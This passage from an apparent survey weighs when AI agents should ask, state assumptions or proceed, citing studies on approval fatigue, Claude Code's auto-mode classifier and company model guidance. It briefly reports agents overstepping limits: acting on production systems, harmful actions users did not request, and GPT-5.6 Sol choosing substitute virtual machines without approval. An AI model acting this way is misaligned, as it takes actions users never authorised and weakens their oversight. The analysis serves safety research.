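Some tasks involve so many choices that asking the user about each one would be impractical. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) proposes letting the agent finish and then showing the user the alternatives at each choice and how they change the result. In the paper's example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state, which makes the tickets cheaper. The price matches the website, so checking the agent's steps would not expose the problem. A map that included the price for non-residents could expose it, if the teacher saw the map before the agent bought the tickets.

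They tested the idea on 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. Each worked on two questions, including whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For each question, experts had already identified several defensible analyses, whose results ranged from negative to positive. Participants gave an initial estimate, saw either several analyses or only the one with the highest or lowest result, and then gave a final estimate.

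The main measure was how far people moved toward an extreme result:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (displayed result − initial estimate)

Someone who first estimates 0, sees a result of 10 and then estimates 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. Showing people several analyses lowered the average weight by 0.28 and brought their final estimates closer to the median result. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the display and rated the task 0.67 points more demanding on a nine-point scale. Nine analyses seemed to help slightly more than three, but the difference was too uncertain to be sure.

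People seldom thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different variable or statistical model. A full record of an agent's steps may therefore do little to help users see the choices it passed over.

The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use than in the study, because an agent's single result won't usually be the most extreme one available. The study also tested only whether people can use good alternatives, since experts had written the analysis paths. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues leave open whether an agent could produce equally good ones.

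### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sampled answers or plans | Several responses and a way to group them | Readings the model rarely or never chooses, and readings that share an answer |
| Running candidate programs | Safe execution and varied test inputs | Differences that no test input exposes |
| Listing readings first | A prompt or training that asks for them | Readings the model cannot produce when asked |
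| Information-gain questions | A list of candidates and a user who can answer | Readings outside the list, and the cost of a wrong action |
| ProvenanceGuard | The request, tool descriptions, history and the agent's plan | Actions that only read, text the agent composes, and alternatives the checking model overlooks |
| Agentic Path Maps | Worked-out alternatives and a user with time to review them | Choices left off the map, and harm done before the user sees it |

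Combining these methods helps most when their candidate readings come from different sources. Ten samples, a list of readings and ProvenanceGuard's last check could all miss `release-4` if the same model generates the candidates each time. The harness could instead list every branch in the repository and have the model explain why each one does or doesn't fit the request. This works when the alternatives are objects a program can list, but no command can list a user's possible reasons for wanting a branch gone or the rules they forgot to mention.

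## When should an agent ask, state an assumption, or proceed?

An agent that finds several readings of a request still has to decide how to act. Suppose it thinks "delete the old branch" most likely refers to `payments-2023`. It can ask the user, delete the branch and say which one it chose, or delete it without comment. The best choice depends on how likely the agent is to be right, how much damage a mistake would do, and how much trouble a question would cause the user.

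### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the agent's leading reading is correct. Acting on the correct reading is worth G, and acting on a wrong one costs L. Asking costs c and settles the matter, so the agent then does the right thing. The average values are:

Act: pG − (1 − p)L

Ask: G − c

Acting is better when pG − (1 − p)L > G − c, which rearranges to

p > 1 − c/(G + L)

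The sum G + L is the full price of a mistake, because the agent does damage and also fails to do the job.

If G = 10, c = 2 and a deletion is permanent, with a loss of 100 if it is a mistake, the agent should act only if it is more than 98% sure. If the team can restore the branch from a backup and the loss is only 1, 82% is enough. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore ask in the first case and proceed in the second. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested showed little sign of this pattern, since they acted almost as often on shared or production systems as in contained settings.

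The rule fails if the agent has thought of only one reading. The agent then gives that reading a probability of 1, which is above the threshold whenever asking has any downside, so it proceeds without asking, however serious a mistake would be.

A record of past wrong guesses can partly correct for this. If the agent guessed wrong on three of its last 20 similar tasks, it has little basis for a p above 0.85. At 0.85 it would still delete a branch that has a backup, but it would ask before a permanent deletion. The record helps only if someone pointed out the mistakes, because an agent whose wrong guesses go unnoticed will appear to have a perfect record.

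### Estimating how likely the agent is to be right

Language models can estimate p, but they may be right less often than the estimate implies. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cutoff using tasks with known answers.

A language model assigns a probability to each of several actions a robot could take. The designers then set a cutoff, using the probabilities the model gave to the right action in a set of practice tasks. Suppose they have 99 practice tasks and want the robot to keep the right action under consideration at least 90% of the time. They find the highest cutoff that the right action met in at least 90 of the 99 tasks, say 0.2. On a new task, the robot keeps every action with a probability of 0.2 or more. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out, and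 if several remain, it asks for help.

With this cutoff, an agent that gave the three branches probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would ask the user to choose between the first two. If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05, it would go ahead.

The method can still meet its 90% target when the model is overconfident, but the robot may ask too often to be useful. Suppose the model always gives one action a probability of 1, but that action is right only 80% of the time. The right action then has a probability of zero in a fifth of the practice tasks, so only a cutoff of zero can meet the target. With that cutoff, the robot keeps every action on its list and asks every time. If the right action is often missing from the list, no cutoff can meet the target, but the practice tasks will reveal the problem.

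The 90% figure is an average over tasks that resemble the practice ones, so the guarantee no longer applies when a robot starts a different kind of work. Every mistake also counts equally, so designers who care more about some mistakes would need a stricter target for the actions that could cause them.

A simpler approach, used in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), is to have the agent rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 before each action, separately from its confidence in the action. Zero means the request settles every detail, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference about something they left open, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask for clarification.

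The prompt also tells the agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option. This should prevent some needless questions, because users may not care about every detail they leave open. But the rating comes from the same model that may have overlooked an interpretation, and a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for how serious a mistake would be.

### Giving the search for gaps to a separate agent

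In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested a multi-agent system that separates detecting missing information from writing code. They used a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, in which the instructions lacked important context. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the OpenHands harness, the system solved 69.40% of the problems, compared with 61.20% for a standard single agent. Edwards and Schuster report that this closed the gap with agents that had full instructions. The system also saved its questions for the more complex problems.

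A separate agent may help because it has no code to finish and can focus on finding gaps. But it may work mainly as a reminder to look for them, like the warning that made Tao and colleagues' search agents better at deciding when to ask. It would be useful to compare it with a single agent given the same reminder.

An earlier system, *Curiosity by Design* (2025), used a similar division. One model classified coding requests as clear or unclear, and another wrote questions for the unclear ones. This check happened before any code was written, so it couldn't catch gaps that become apparent only during the work, as most of those in HiL-Bench did.

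*CONTRA* (2026) argues that Edwards and Schuster's method often misses necessary questions because it relies on the model's judgment about whether to ask. CONTRA instead generates a broad set of possible questions, then filters them for those whose answers would change what the program does. It had the highest F1 score of the four methods compared, in tests with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and a limit of five questions. F1 measures the choice of questions rather than the finished programs, and Tao and colleagues found that much better decisions about when to ask brought only a modest gain in correct answers.

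### Training models to ask

A model can also learn when to ask without estimating a probability. Suppose training gives it 10 points for a correct result, subtracts 2 for each question, and subtracts 100 for a harmful mistake. If the model guesses correctly 90% of the time on some kind of request, guessing earns −1 point on average and asking earns 8. If the penalty for a harmful mistake were only 1 point, guessing would earn 8.9 and asking would still earn 8. Reinforcement learning would push the model toward asking in the first case and guessing in the second, consistent with the threshold rule.

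*Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to improve the questions that models ask about underspecified software tasks and to reduce the demands on users. What a model learns depends on how well the rewards match real use. If nobody answers questions during training, asking takes time and earns no reward, so the model learns not to ask. If questions carry no penalty, training does nothing to discourage unnecessary ones. If all the training requests are unclear, the model may end up always asking something, as Gopher did.

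Developers could instead train models to copy the questions people ask, but people's decisions to ask may be a poor guide for a model, because it can be uncertain where a person isn't. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (2024) reached this conclusion by studying a game in which one player describes a clipart scene and another tries to draw it. It proposed a drawing agent that asks when its own uncertainty is high.

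*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) found an even weaker connection between ambiguous wording and people's questions. It examined 100 conversations from a Minecraft building task in which an "architect", who can see the target structure, gives instructions to a "builder", who places the blocks. The conversations contained 182 clarification questions and 218 requests for confirmation, but the paper found only one case in which a clarification question was even close to being about an earlier ambiguous reference to something already said.

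Much of the ambiguity was harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", it hardly matters what "that" refers to. The builders asked more often about the task itself, such as whether a pattern would repeat, or placed some blocks and then asked, "like that?" The language models in the study instead asked more about ambiguous references and less about the task.

The builders' habits make sense in a game where anyone can remove a misplaced block, but they are weaker evidence about what an agent should do before deleting a database. Even in the game, guessing sometimes created extra work. When one architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the builder went ahead without asking and later had to make extensive changes. A language model given the same conversation asked whether to mirror the blocks across a particular plane.

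### The case against asking more

Questions interrupt people, and the interruptions add up on longer tasks. An agent that works for hours may make hundreds of choices, and a user who has to answer a question about each might as well do the work themselves. If the user is away, the agent may also sit idle until they return.

The threshold rule assumes that the user knows the answer, which isn't always true. If they know it only half the time, and the agent acts on its best guess when they don't, a question is worth half as much. With G = 10, c = 2 and L = 1, the confidence needed to proceed without asking falls from 82% to 64%. Asking can still be worthwhile before a permanent deletion, because an agent that gets no useful answer can leave the branch alone.

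A user may also answer confidently and be wrong. The PocketOS team didn't know that the token their agent found could delete volumes. If the agent had asked only whether it could use the token, the team might have agreed.

Frequent requests for approval can also make people stop reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and it called the problem "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

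In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. These results are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, because most of the commands in that rate were probably safe.

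The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic alternative to manual approval. But the decline within sessions is what one would expect if people get used to approving requests. Claude Code's users also evidently find the requests tiresome, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

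These results concern requests for permission. Clarifying questions may hold people's attention better, because a user can't answer "Which branch do you mean?" by clicking "yes". But if an agent asks too many of them, its users could still get into the habit of accepting whichever option it lists first.

### Ways to ask less often

An agent can often reduce the cost of a mistake instead of asking. It might make a backup before deleting a branch, then tell the user which branch it chose. Suppose the agent is 90% sure, the user spots a wrong choice nine times in ten, and correcting it costs 1 point. With G = 10 and c = 2, the options compare as follows:

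| What the agent does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Asks first | 8.0 |
| Deletes permanently (a mistake costs 100) | −1.0 |
| Backs up, deletes and says nothing (an unnoticed mistake costs 1) | 8.9 |
| Backs up, deletes and states its assumption | 9.8 |

With these numbers, backing up the branch and stating the assumption is better than asking, no matter how unsure the agent is. But stating the assumption helps little when a deletion is permanent, because the work is gone by the time the user reads it. An agent also can't undo sending an email or disclosing private records. A user who checks only the result may also miss a broken access rule, as with Huang and colleagues' identical reports.

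An agent can also put several assumptions into one plan for the user to check. Suppose a task involves 20 separate choices, the agent is 95% sure of each, and each mistake loses 11 points. Proceeding without checking loses 11 points on average (20 × 0.05 × 11), and asking 20 questions at 2 points each loses 40. If checking a single plan loses 5 points and the user finds every mistake, the plan is better than either. People seem to read plans more carefully than individual requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests.

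Agents can also save their questions for dangerous steps. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August 2026, uses a classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This fits the threshold rule, because when a mistake would be very harmful, the agent needs to be almost certain before acting, and a precise estimate of p matters less.

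In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and missed six that a tester had refused. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the users chose their own settings and may have given the agent different work.

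The classifier still has to interpret what the user allowed. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the history of a shared branch. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000, so it caused few interruptions.

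An agent that asks only before irreversible actions will also miss some misunderstandings that waste a lot of the user's time. For example, it could spend a night writing a report on the wrong question without doing anything irreversible.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a model unsure of a user's intent should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. The model should also assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions.

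OpenAI's instructions are stricter for agents. When a user's goals are unclear, an agent should try to minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. It should also agree with the user on what it may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI warns against drawing these limits so narrowly that users have to confirm trivial steps and start approving everything automatically.

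Two of its examples resemble the alternatives to asking many separate questions. In the first, a user wants a business trip booked, and the agent presents a single list of its assumptions for approval, including nonstop flights and a $4,000 budget. In the second, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the agent offers to archive them instead so that mistakes can be undone.

OpenAI added the principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a notice of the October 29, 2026 revision, which reorganized the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and changed the 2025 instructions on side effects.

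Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what someone wants and to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also consider the purpose behind a request and standards the user might never think to mention, such as keeping code in the same programming language. It should avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity".

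The two passages emphasize different parts of the threshold rule. Anthropic's is mainly about p, how plausible each interpretation is, while OpenAI's instructions for agents are mainly about L, how bad a mistake would be. They could lead to different behavior when an agent is 95% sure which branch to delete and the deletion is permanent. With the numbers used earlier, a 5% doubt is enough to justify a question, though it might not seem like genuine ambiguity. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid inappropriately harmful actions, which could lead it to ask anyway.

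The difference partly reflects how the companies approach rules. Anthropic generally prefers developing a model's judgment to giving it firm rules, but accepts that rules make more sense when errors are severe. It also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, which gives Claude a reason not to ask about every slight doubt. Neither passage sets a confidence level below which a model should stop and ask.

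Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol picked substitutes for the virtual machines it couldn't find, even though agents were already supposed to seek approval before going beyond the agreed task under the 2025 *Model Spec*.
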